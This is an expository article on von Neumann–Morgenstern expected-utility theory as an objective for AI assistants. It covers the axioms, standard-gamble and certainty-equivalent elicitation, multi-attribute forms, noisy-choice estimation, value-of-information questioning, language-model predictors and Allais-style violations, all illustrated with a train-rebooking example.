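# Using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as objectives for AI systems

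## What a utility measured by lotteries is, and what an AI would use it for

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that an observer works out from a person's choices between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced it in 1944 as groundwork for their theory of games, and it has since become the standard way economists describe choice under risk. In work on AI, it is a candidate objective for systems that make decisions for people when the outcomes are uncertain.

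A system in that position needs to know more than what a person likes best. Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, each rely on an AI assistant, and both prefer arriving on time to arriving an hour late, and arriving an hour late to missing the trip. Their connection is disrupted. The assistant can rebook them onto a slower route, which will certainly make them an hour late, or keep the original connection, which gives them a 75% chance of arriving on time and a 25% chance of missing the trip. Ana and Ben rank the three outcomes the same way, but that ranking doesn't determine which option either of them would want.

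Each option is what the field calls a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The sure delay is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. If the assistant also has a utility for each outcome, it can compute each option's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and pick the option with the higher expected utility.

| | On time | An hour late | Trip missed | Expected utility of the sure delay | Expected utility of the gamble |
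|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

For the gamble, the sum is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. This is higher than Ana's 0.7 for "an hour late" but lower than Ben's 0.9, so the assistant should gamble for Ana and rebook Ben. Because the best and worst outcomes are set at 1 and 0, the number for "an hour late" is the chance of arriving on time at which the person would switch between rebooking and gambling. Ana would gamble at any chance above 70%, and Ben only above 90%. Their shared ranking of the outcomes is consistent with any switching point between 0% and 100%.

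Ordinal data, such as the ranking, give only an order. Cardinal data also give the relative size of the differences, and many economists once doubted that anyone could get such data from a person's choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their challenge with an onlooker who sees you choose tea over coffee. The onlooker learns which you like more, but how could they find out that you like it twice as much? Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes how economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences alone, and how von Neumann and Morgenstern revived cardinal utility almost immediately afterward. The profession remained wary, and according to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), cardinal utility functions still cannot legitimately represent choice data by the standards of today's microeconomics.

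In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked about preferences between gambles as well as certain outcomes, a possibility the philosopher Frank Ramsey had seen in 1926. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and can choose either a cup of coffee or a fair coin flip between tea and milk. Choosing the coffee shows that the step from milk to coffee counts for more than the step from coffee to tea, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Varying the odds until the person is indifferent between the two options turns this comparison into a number.

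### The four axioms

The numbers exist only for someone whose choices hang together in certain ways. Write p ≿ q when the person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q when they strictly prefer p, and p ∼ q when they are indifferent. Write αp + (1−α)r for the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. The modern list of axioms is then:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries. For all p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
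- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in circles. If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it decides the matter. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a comparison as it was. For any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r.

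Independence attracts most of the criticism, and people violate it in experiments, but its appeal is easy to see. Suppose Ana prefers the 75% gamble to the sure delay, then learns of a 40% chance that a strike will stop every train, whichever option she picks. The strike affects both options equally, so under independence she should still prefer the gamble.

Continuity seems harmless for an ordinary train trip, but less so when the stakes are higher. If missing the trip meant missing her father's funeral, Ana might take the sure delay over any gamble that risked missing it, however good the odds. No finite utility for "trip missed" would then reproduce her choices. Because vNM utilities are finite, an AI built on them will accept a small enough chance of the worst outcome in exchange for any gain. Anyone who wants an absolute prohibition has to add it outside the utility function.

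Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two options nor call them equally good, and they regarded how often this happens as a question of fact. They noted that dropping the axiom leads to a utility made up of several numbers instead of one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms include none called independence. They reasoned about "abstract utilities", so two equally desirable options already count as one object, and swapping one for the other inside a gamble needs no separate axiom. They did state that a two-stage gamble is as good as the one-stage gamble with the same final chances, a rule that modern notation tends to hide. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, Reduction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it came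 closest of their axioms to excluding a taste for gambling itself. If Ana enjoys or dreads the suspense of a tight connection, three numbers on three outcomes can't represent that, and the outcomes need a fuller description ("on time after an hour of worry").

### The theorem, and how to build the numbers

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function u such that p ≿ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

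For a finite list of outcomes, the proof also gives a method for measuring utilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents it in its usual form. The method assigns utility 1 to the person's best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any other outcome x, the utility u(x) is the probability α at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. Decision analysts call this comparison a standard gamble. Continuity ensures that such an α exists, and independence ensures that there is only one, because under independence a higher chance of the best outcome is always an improvement.

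Now take any lottery whatever. Replace each outcome in it by the equivalent mixture of best and worst, as independence permits, and multiply the probabilities through. What remains is a lottery between the best and the worst outcome alone, and the chance of the best one is

Σ p(x) u(x),

which is the expected utility. Of two lotteries reduced in this way, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

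Suppose the assistant finds two more routes. The first gives a 50% chance of arriving on time, a 40% chance of being an hour late and a 10% chance of missing the trip. The second gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of missing the trip. For Ana, an hour's delay is as good as a 70% chance of arriving on time, so the first route comes to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 and the second, at 0.80, is slightly better. For Ben, the first route comes to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, which is higher than 0.80, so he should take it. The assistant can make these comparisons without having asked either of them about these routes. In *Representation Theorems in Alignment*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, algon-33 (2026) says the interesting part of the theorem is that a single number per outcome encodes a person's preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

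The recipe also works for an outcome added later that falls outside the original range. If Ana is indifferent between arriving on time for certain and an 80% chance of arriving on time in first class (with a 20% chance of missing the trip), then 0.8 × u = 1, so the first-class arrival has utility u = 1.25.

Li presents the theorem as machine-checked in the proof assistant Lean 4 and offers it as a foundation for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Li's continuity axiom, as printed, applies whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r. If q is p itself, the axiom requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be preferred to p. Independence rules that out, so only someone indifferent among all outcomes can satisfy all the axioms. (Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r, as above, removes the problem.) Li's definition of an aligned AI has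 a similar flaw. For a lottery that risks a catastrophe, the safety clause requires only that the AI like some lottery at least as much, and the risky lottery itself meets that requirement. In the code, Li also assumes rather than proves that a reward model learned from human comparisons will be consistent.

None of this affects the theorem, which has sound ordinary proofs. But it shows how little consistency guarantees. A system that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms whatever numbers it uses, even if they have nothing to do with what Ana wants.

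### What stays arbitrary

Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 was a convention. If u reproduces a person's choices between lotteries, so does k·u + c for any positive k and any c, and no other function on the outcomes does. The constant k changes the scale and c moves the zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second is twice the first only in Celsius, but a step of 10 Celsius degrees is 18 Fahrenheit degrees anywhere on the scale.

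Ana's 1, 0.7 and 0 could therefore just as well be 50, 20 and −50. "An hour late is 70% as good as on time" is true of the first set and false of the second, so it isn't a meaningful statement about Ana. The ratios of differences are the same in both sets. In each, an hour late is 70% of the way from a missed trip to on time.

We can use the ratio to check whether two sets of numbers describe the same preferences. Li uses the same three values, 1, 0.7 and 0, for a choice of holidays, and gives 5, 3.5 and 1 as a rescaling of them. But (3.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) is 0.625, not 0.7, so the middle number should be 3.8. An assistant using 5, 3.5 and 1 would choose a gamble for Ana with a 65% chance of arriving on time, which she would refuse.

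Ana's and Ben's utility scales are set independently. His utilities could be 1,000, 900 and 0, so that an hour's delay lowers his utility by 100 instead of 0.1, and he would still make the same choices. Suppose a fast train has one seat left, and whoever doesn't get it arrives an hour late. Ana's loss of 0.3 is larger than Ben's loss of 0.1 only because both scales were chosen to run from 0 to 1, so it isn't a reason to give her the seat. We can still compare their choices. Ben wants better odds than Ana before he will gamble, and that remains true however their utilities are rescaled. But whether the delay matters more to her than to him is an interpersonal comparison, and von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote more than once that their method gives no basis for one.

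### What the numbers are not

The word "utility" here refers to numbers that summarise an agent's preferences. The preferences come first, though people often imagine utility as a quantity of something in the head. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, revisited the original passages partly because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing. In the original, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown too much, and replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

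Ben's 0.9 could mean that an hour's delay hardly bothers him, or that it bothers him as much as it does Ana and he also hates leaving things to chance. He would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell which is true by asking him about lotteries. The 0.9 therefore doesn't measure his pleasure. Likewise, in the tea and coffee example, one step "counts for more" than another in decisions about gambles, and perhaps in no other sense.

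The numbers do not measure welfare either. Ana may want to be on time for a friend's sake, at some cost to herself, or because she has the wrong start time for a concert, and either way the wish enters her utilities at full strength. (This becomes a serious objection once someone proposes to add up different people's utilities.)

These utilities also don't show what a person ought to want, because the axioms restrict the pattern of preferences, not their content. A man who ranked missing the trip first and arriving on time last could satisfy all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide from its use as a description of how they do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the usual argument for the normative account in three premises. Rational preferences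 satisfy the axioms, preferences that satisfy the axioms have a representing function u, and this u is the person's true utility function. The conclusion is that a rational person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which the theorem does not establish. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in a 2011 article whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, go further, arguing that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule of maximising expected utility at all.

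An assistant doesn't need most of that argument. If Ana's answers satisfy the axioms and she wants her decisions to stay consistent with them, it can use the numbers to extend her answers to gambles she has never considered. Whether acting on her preferences is good for her, or good at all, is a separate value judgment.

The probabilities in this theory are given in the problem, like the 75% above. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies, and Fishburn observes in a survey of the field that their theory bypasses personal probability. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts instead from a person's choices among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. If those choices satisfy Savage's axioms, they yield both the person's probabilities for the states and the person's utilities for the outcomes.

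### From the numbers to a working assistant

Building an assistant on these utilities takes six steps, roughly in this order:

1. Measure. Someone has to put lottery questions to Ana until every outcome that matters has a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems on people's judgments, typically uses comparisons between two outputs and no lotteries.
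2. Repair. Ana's answers may imply 0.7 when the question comes in one form and 0.8 when it comes in another. With a 75% connection on offer, the booking depends on which answer the designers keep.
3. Turn the numbers into an objective. "On time" and "an hour late" are end points, whereas the assistant acts over several hours, and its designers have to settle which courses of events count as which outcome.
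4. Act under uncertainty about the utilities themselves. The assistant may know only that Ana's number lies somewhere between 0.65 and 0.8, and it has to book, or ask her something more, before it can find out.
5. Combine across people. If Ana and Ben travel together, one booking serves both, and a rule for adding their utilities has to relate two scales that their choices leave free.
6. Check. Show Ana and Ben the options and the odds, including some that no earlier question covered, and compare what they pick with what the assistant would have booked.

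## Measuring one person's utilities with lottery questions

### Deciding what an outcome is

The assistant's designers must first write down the outcomes it will ask Ana about. The measurement procedure in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies to descriptions that specify everything a person ultimately cares about. "An hour late" is incomplete because Ana may care whether her friends will still be at dinner when she arrives. If the description leaves this out, she will guess.

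Suppose arriving an hour late is worth 0.8 to Ana if dinner is still going and 0.3 if it is over, and she thinks there is an 80% chance it is still going. Her answer will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, which combines what she wants with what she expects. If the assistant knows the restaurant is closing early that evening, it should use 0.3. If it still uses 0.7, it will turn down a 50% chance of arriving on time, which Ana would take.

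The designers also have to decide how much of the future an outcome includes. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a decision model for women considering prenatal tests that carry some risk of miscarriage. Each outcome in the model records the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. Later pregnancy is included because a miscarriage or termination may reduce the chance of one. A reasonable rule is to include a later event if the person cares about it and the decision changes its probability. Covering more of the future adds outcomes to ask about, but covering less means the person has to guess more about what happens later when answering the questions.

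The questions should also be about outcomes rather than actions. To answer "Shall I rebook you?", Ana has to combine her preferences with her own view of the trains, and the assistant probably has better information about the trains than she does. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to asking people which of two patients should get an organ, and instead ask about the results of the allocation system as a whole.

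The two anchors, the outcomes set at 1 and 0, should be easy to picture and not too far in value from the outcomes in between. If the worst outcome were dying in a rail crash, an hour's delay would have a utility so close to 1 that Ana would have to tell a 99.9999% chance from a 99.99999% chance. With "trip missed" as the worst outcome, the questions involve odds she can think about. If a worse outcome comes up later, the scale can extend below 0, just as the first-class arrival extended it above 1. Suppose Ana is indifferent between missing the trip for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of being stranded overnight. Then 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u, so being stranded has utility −4.

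### Standard gambles, with a worked example

Ana's trip has four possible outcomes: she arrives on time, arrives an hour late, arrives four hours late, or misses the trip. The assistant asks her to choose between a guaranteed one-hour delay and a gamble between arriving on time and missing the trip, and it changes the odds until she has no preference. She takes the delay when the chance of arriving on time is 50%, gambles at 75%, and takes the delay again at 60%. At 70% she has no preference, so the one-hour delay has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where missing the trip is 0 and arriving on time is 1. The same procedure gives the four-hour delay a utility of 0.4.

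Halving the remaining range in this way is a binary search. Interviewers in medicine more often use titration, in which they lower the chance in small steps until the answer changes, or they alternate between high and low chances, which Chajewska and colleagues call ping-pong. All of these methods would give the same value for someone who satisfies the axioms and answers without error, but Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that real people's final values depend on the sequence of questions. Answers are also least reliable close to the indifference point, where every search finishes.

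So it is worth measuring the same utilities again in a different way. The last two questions in the table do this by using the middle outcomes as prizes. We write a for the utility of being an hour late and b for the utility of being four hours late.

| Certain outcome | Better result of the gamble | Worse result of the gamble | Chance of the better result at which Ana is indifferent | What it implies |
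|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late | On time | Trip missed | 70% | a = 0.7 |
| Four hours late | On time | Trip missed | 40% | b = 0.4 |
| An hour late | On time | Four hours late | 50% | a = 0.5 + 0.5b |
| Four hours late | An hour late | Trip missed | 57% | b = 0.57a |

The last two answers determine both utilities on their own. Substituting one equation into the other gives a = 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 0.7, and then b ≈ 0.4. These values match those from the first two answers, so the assistant has some reason to trust them.

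If Ana had answered 65% to the last question, the second chain would have given a = 0.74 and b = 0.48. Using the first chain's utilities, the assistant would prefer a 45% chance of arriving on time to a certain four-hour delay, but using the second chain's, it would prefer the delay. We can't tell from the arithmetic which answer was mistaken, or whether Ana has a stable utility function at all. Some of these disagreements come from probability weighting, which means treating stated chances as larger or smaller than they are. The trade-off method of questioning is one response to this problem.

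### Certainty equivalents

For continuous quantities such as money or time, it is often easier to fix the odds and let the person adjust the amount. The sure amount that a person finds as good as a gamble is called the gamble's certainty equivalent.

Suppose the railway pays compensation of up to $1,000. The assistant sets u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, and asks Ana what certain payment is as good as a coin flip between the two. If she answers $400, then u($400) = 0.5. If she then values a coin flip between $0 and $400 at $180, u($180) = 0.25, and if she values one between $400 and $1,000 at $670, u($670) = 0.75. Her three answers and the two endpoints give five points on the curve, which the assistant can join up. To check her answers, the assistant can ask about a coin flip between $180 and $670. Its expected utility is 0.5, so Ana should value it at $400.

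Ana would accept $400 in place of a gamble that pays $500 on average, so she is risk-averse about money. Her utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. With certainty equivalents, she doesn't have to think about probabilities such as 62%, but her first answer becomes a prize in later questions. If $400 was wrong, the points at utilities 0.25 and 0.75 will be wrong too.

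### Outcomes with several attributes

Ana now has one scale for delays and another for compensation, each running from 0 to 1. A real booking involves both, along with comfort, luggage and the number of changes. If each of these five attributes has four levels, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and the assistant would still have 1,022 utilities to measure after fixing the two anchors.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives the standard way out, which is to find conditions under which a person's utility for a combination follows from separate utilities for its parts. The simplest form is a weighted sum,

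u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

with weights that add up to 1. It holds when the person's preferences between lotteries depend only on the chances for each attribute taken separately, a condition called additive independence.

We can test additive independence with a single pair of gambles. In the first, a coin flip decides between arriving on time with $1,000 and missing the trip with nothing. In the second, it decides between arriving on time with nothing and missing the trip with $1,000. Both give Ana an even chance of arriving on time and an even chance of $1,000, so if additive independence holds, she must be indifferent between them. She may well prefer the second gamble, in which the money makes up for a missed trip. In that case, no weighted sum can represent her preferences.

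A weaker condition allows for this. Mutual utility independence requires that Ana's preferences between gambles on the delay stay the same whatever fixed amount of compensation comes with them, and the other way round. (With more than two attributes, the condition has to hold for every group of them.) The utility function is then either the weighted sum or the multiplicative form,

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁u₁)(1 + K·k₂u₂) … (1 + K·kₙuₙ),

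where K is a single number that the weights determine. Each weight kᵢ is the utility of the outcome in which attribute i is at its best and everything else at its worst, so one standard gamble measures it.

Suppose Ana gives 0.8 to arriving on time with no money and 0.3 to missing the trip with $1,000. These add up to 1.1, while the best outcome has utility 1, so there has to be a correction of −0.1. For two attributes the formula reduces to

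u = 0.8·u(delay) + 0.3·u(money) − 0.1·u(delay)·u(money).

Arriving four hours late with $400 then has utility 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, although nobody asked her about that combination. Arriving an hour late with nothing has utility 0.56, so she should prefer it.

With five attributes of four levels each, the weighted sum has 14 unknown parameters, the multiplicative form has 15, and a utility function with no assumed structure has 1,022. Other forms fall between these extremes. The prenatal model of Chajewska and colleagues has 108 combinations, of which more than 70 are medically realistic. They describe writing the utility as a sum of functions that each cover a few attributes together, which reduces the number of parameters to 27.

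Some such assumption is unavoidable when there are many attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if two people's utilities can be any functions that never fall as an attribute improves, the information needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. They instead assume that utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the attributes' values, and need about 40 comparisons per participant. Their questions compare certain outcomes, so the answers can show that a linear formula orders those outcomes correctly, but many formulas that imply different attitudes to risk would give the same order. Using the linear formula to rank gambles is a further assumption, which a few lottery questions could test.

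### Estimating utilities from answers that contain errors

People asked the same lottery question twice don't always give the same answer. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite an average consistency of 75–85% in risky choices. If an interviewer discards half the range after every answer, one wrong answer permanently excludes the true value. The same problem affects methods like the one in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which narrows down a set of possible utility functions and explicitly assumes that every answer is correct.

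Chen and Liu treat errors as part of the model. When a person considers a lottery Y, its value to them at that moment is

U(Y) = E[u(Y)] + ε,

where E[u(Y)] is the expected utility and ε is a random error, drawn afresh each time from a bell-like curve called a Gumbel distribution. The number σ sets the typical size of the error. The person picks whichever lottery has the higher momentary value, so the probability of choosing W over Y works out as

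1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)])/σ)).

If two lotteries are equally good, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. As the gap in expected utility grows relative to σ, the probability of choosing the better lottery rises towards 100%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option over another grows with the difference between their scores. Here, the scores are expected utilities.

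Repeated answers to two questions can determine both unknowns. Suppose Ana chooses many times between a guaranteed one-hour delay and a gamble. She gambles 27% of the time when the gamble gives a 60% chance of arriving on time, and 73% of the time when the chance is 80%. These frequencies are equally far from 50%, so her indifference point is midway between the two chances, at 0.7. How steeply the frequency rises between the two questions gives σ, which is about 0.1. A person with the same utilities and a larger σ would gamble closer to half the time on both questions.

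The general method is maximum likelihood: choose the utility function and the σ that make the observed answers most probable. Chen and Liu don't assume a formula for the curve. They require only that it

- runs from 0 at the lowest amount to 1 at the highest,
- never falls,
- is concave, which means the person is risk-averse, and
- is nowhere steeper than a set limit.

Only the amounts that appear in some lottery affect the likelihood, so it is enough to estimate utilities at those amounts and draw straight lines between them. Dividing every utility by σ makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the best fit without getting stuck at a local optimum.

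The best fit has an infinite σ when no curve of the permitted shape gives the chosen lotteries more total expected utility than the rejected ones. The designers then have reason to question the shape restrictions, or the assumption that this person maximises expected utility. If some curve agrees with every answer, the estimated σ falls to whatever minimum the designers have set, so they learn little from it about how error-prone the person is.

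Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person with a known utility curve over amounts up to $100,000. With 50 distinct amounts and up to 5,000 questions, the estimates moved towards the true values when the program estimated σ along with the curve. When the program fixed σ at a wrong value (1 or 100 instead of the true 10), the errors hardly shrank however many questions it asked. Imposing the shape restrictions made the estimates converge faster, as one would expect, because the simulated person was risk-averse by construction. For someone who enjoys long shots, the same restrictions would push the estimate away from the truth.

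The tests don't show how many questions a real person would need, because the simulated person answers almost at random. With utilities between 0 and 1 and σ at 10, it chooses the best outcome over the worst only 52.5% of the time. Real people are far more reliable. With 200 distinct amounts and 1,000 questions, the largest error averaged 0.15 when the questions were varied enough to pin down every utility, and 0.24 when they weren't. Chen and Liu measure these errors in utility divided by σ, and both are larger than the entire range of the true curve on that scale, which is 0 to 0.1. Part of the error comes from misjudging σ, so the estimated shape of the curve may be more accurate than these figures suggest, but 1,000 questions is far more than anyone would sit through. Designers would learn much more from a trial with people, or at least from one with σ near 0.1.

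Chen and Liu also prove that investing by the estimated curve is robust to response errors. For example, if an investor wants the option with the highest momentary value they can count on 95% of the time, that is still the option with the highest expected utility. This is because the error is assumed to have the same distribution for every lottery, so it lowers this value by the same amount for every option. The result doesn't apply if people make more mistakes with complicated lotteries than with simple ones.

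### Choosing the next question

The assistant can avoid most questions by asking only about what matters for the decision at hand. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the assistant doesn't need utilities for outcomes that can't happen in the present situation, and that even relevant information isn't worth collecting if the burden of asking outweighs the improvement in the decision.

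Chajewska and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They treat a new patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which they learn from the utility functions of earlier patients. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best course of action given the current distribution.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, the program draws many possible utility functions from the distribution, works out the best course of action for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation would be. If the result is below a threshold, it stops and recommends.
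3. Otherwise, pick the question with the highest value of information. Each question has the form "is the utility of outcome x at least s?", put to the patient as one standard gamble with odds s.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision. If V is the expected utility of the best available action, a question is worth

P(yes) × V(after yes) + P(no) × V(after no) − V(now).

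Suppose the assistant knows only that Ana's utility for an hour's delay is between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the alternative is a 75% chance of arriving on time. The delay's average utility is 0.75, so the two options tie. The assistant asks whether her utility is at least 0.75. If she says yes, the average rises to 0.875 and it should rebook her. If she says no, it should take the gamble, which is worth 0.75. Each answer is equally likely, so the question is worth 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.0625. Asking whether her utility is at least 0.6 would be worth only 0.04. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best threshold s always lies at a point where the best action changes, so the program has only a short list of questions to compare. If Ana says yes, the assistant still doesn't know whether her utility is 0.76 or 0.99, but it should rebook her in either case.

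The researchers tried the procedure on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women, learning the distribution from four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. The program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average with a looser threshold, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. It never needed more than 16. The first question was typically 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, which should make it easy to answer. These figures are a best case, because the answers came from stored utility functions rather than from women who could get tired or change their minds.

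The average loss was also small, at most 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale with the looser threshold, but the largest was 0.28. The stopping rule limits only the expected loss, so a woman whose preferences are unusual for the database can lose much more. Wang and Boutilier avoid relying on a distribution by choosing standard gambles that reduce the largest possible loss under any utility function that fits the answers so far.

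In much recent work, researchers instead choose questions by expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the unknown quantity, measured as entropy. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces this measure to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the gamble on offer gives Ana a 90% chance of arriving on time. Asking whether her utility for the delay is at least 0.75 splits the possibilities in half and yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can. Yet the assistant would gamble after either answer, so the question has no value for this booking. Asking about 0.9 yields only 0.72 bits but can change the decision. Information gain makes more sense when the designers want a utility function they can reuse, since a few questions aimed at one decision can leave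 most of the function unknown.

### Language models that ask the questions or guess the answers

Large language models can conduct these interviews in ordinary conversation. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that keeps a collection of candidate utility functions and chooses each question by its expected information gain. Besides comparisons between two options, it can ask the person to state a rule, name a consideration the system has missed, or explain themselves in free text, and it uses each reply as evidence about the candidates. It builds on an earlier system called OPEN, in which a language model invented plausible features for the options. *GUIDE* argues that a utility function over invented features may not predict what people want in real decisions.

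*BED-LLM* (2025) also chooses a language model's questions by information gain, and identifies a difficulty specific to these models. The gain the system calculates in advance has to match how the model's uncertainty actually changes when it sees the answer, and this is hard to achieve.

A language model might instead predict Ana's answers and save her the trouble, but the evidence that this works is weak so far. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted the individual choices of 44 people on a risky-choice problem. It was right 41% of the time from the problem alone, and 61% when it also had demographic information and an instruction to respond like a human. Adding the person's earlier conversation changed this to 59%. On another problem, the demographic information and instruction raised accuracy from 14%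 to 43%, and the conversation raised it to 86%, so a conversation can help a lot, but a designer can't count on it. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini predict risky choices from age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted less accurately in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Newer models may well do better.

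Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models each participant's answers, along with any explanations the participant had written. None of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the linear utility function fitted to the answers.

Even a much better predictor would make mistakes if it relied on demographics alone. If Ana and Ben were the same age and earned the same salary, the assistant would assign them the same utility for an hour's delay. Given a connection with a 75% chance of being made, it would make the same booking for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

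## When a person's answers do not fit a utility function

When two chains of questions give the same delay utilities of 0.7 and 0.74, the assistant can average them and will rarely book the wrong train. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Ana might violate an axiom and stand by her answers, treat a stated probability as higher or lower than it is, answer differently on Tuesday than on Monday, or have no preference between two options. A fix for one of these problems can make another worse.

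### Choices that break independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way no utility function can reproduce. Suppose a draw picks one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
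| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D, and they commonly pick A and D. They take the certain million over B, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

If someone with a utility function u prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0).

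Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0). Preferring D to C gives 0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0), and subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves the opposite inequality. So no values of u fit both preferences, however cautious the person is. The conflict comes from tickets 12–100, shown in the last column of the table. They pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under independence they shouldn't affect either choice.

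In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes. Of these, 82% chose a certain 2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The experimenters then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, and 83% preferred the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, so most people must have switched options.

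The pattern also occurs when no prize is certain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, cite a finding by Drazen Prelec that most respondents prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When a 32% chance of $20,000 is added to both options, most prefer the one with the $30,000 prize.

An assistant that finds this pattern in Ana's answers can show her the table and ask whether she wants to change anything. Leonard Savage, whose theory includes a version of independence, first chose A and D, then laid the tickets out this way and decided that his second choice had been a mistake. But in a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the argument for independence, and most kept their original choices. If Ana also keeps hers, any utility function the assistant uses will contradict one of her two choices.

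### Chances that count for more or less than their size

Probability weighting would explain much of this behaviour. To describe how a stated probability p turns into the weight w(p) that it gets in a choice, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

in which a single number γ controls the distortion. When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. Below 1, small chances count for more than their size and large chances for less.

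Their data came from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance of $100 at $78. The median γ for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%.

Standard gambles, the questions that produced Ana's and Ben's utilities, are directly exposed to this. Ben was indifferent between an hour's delay and a 90% chance of arriving on time. If he weights chances like the median student, his answer means that

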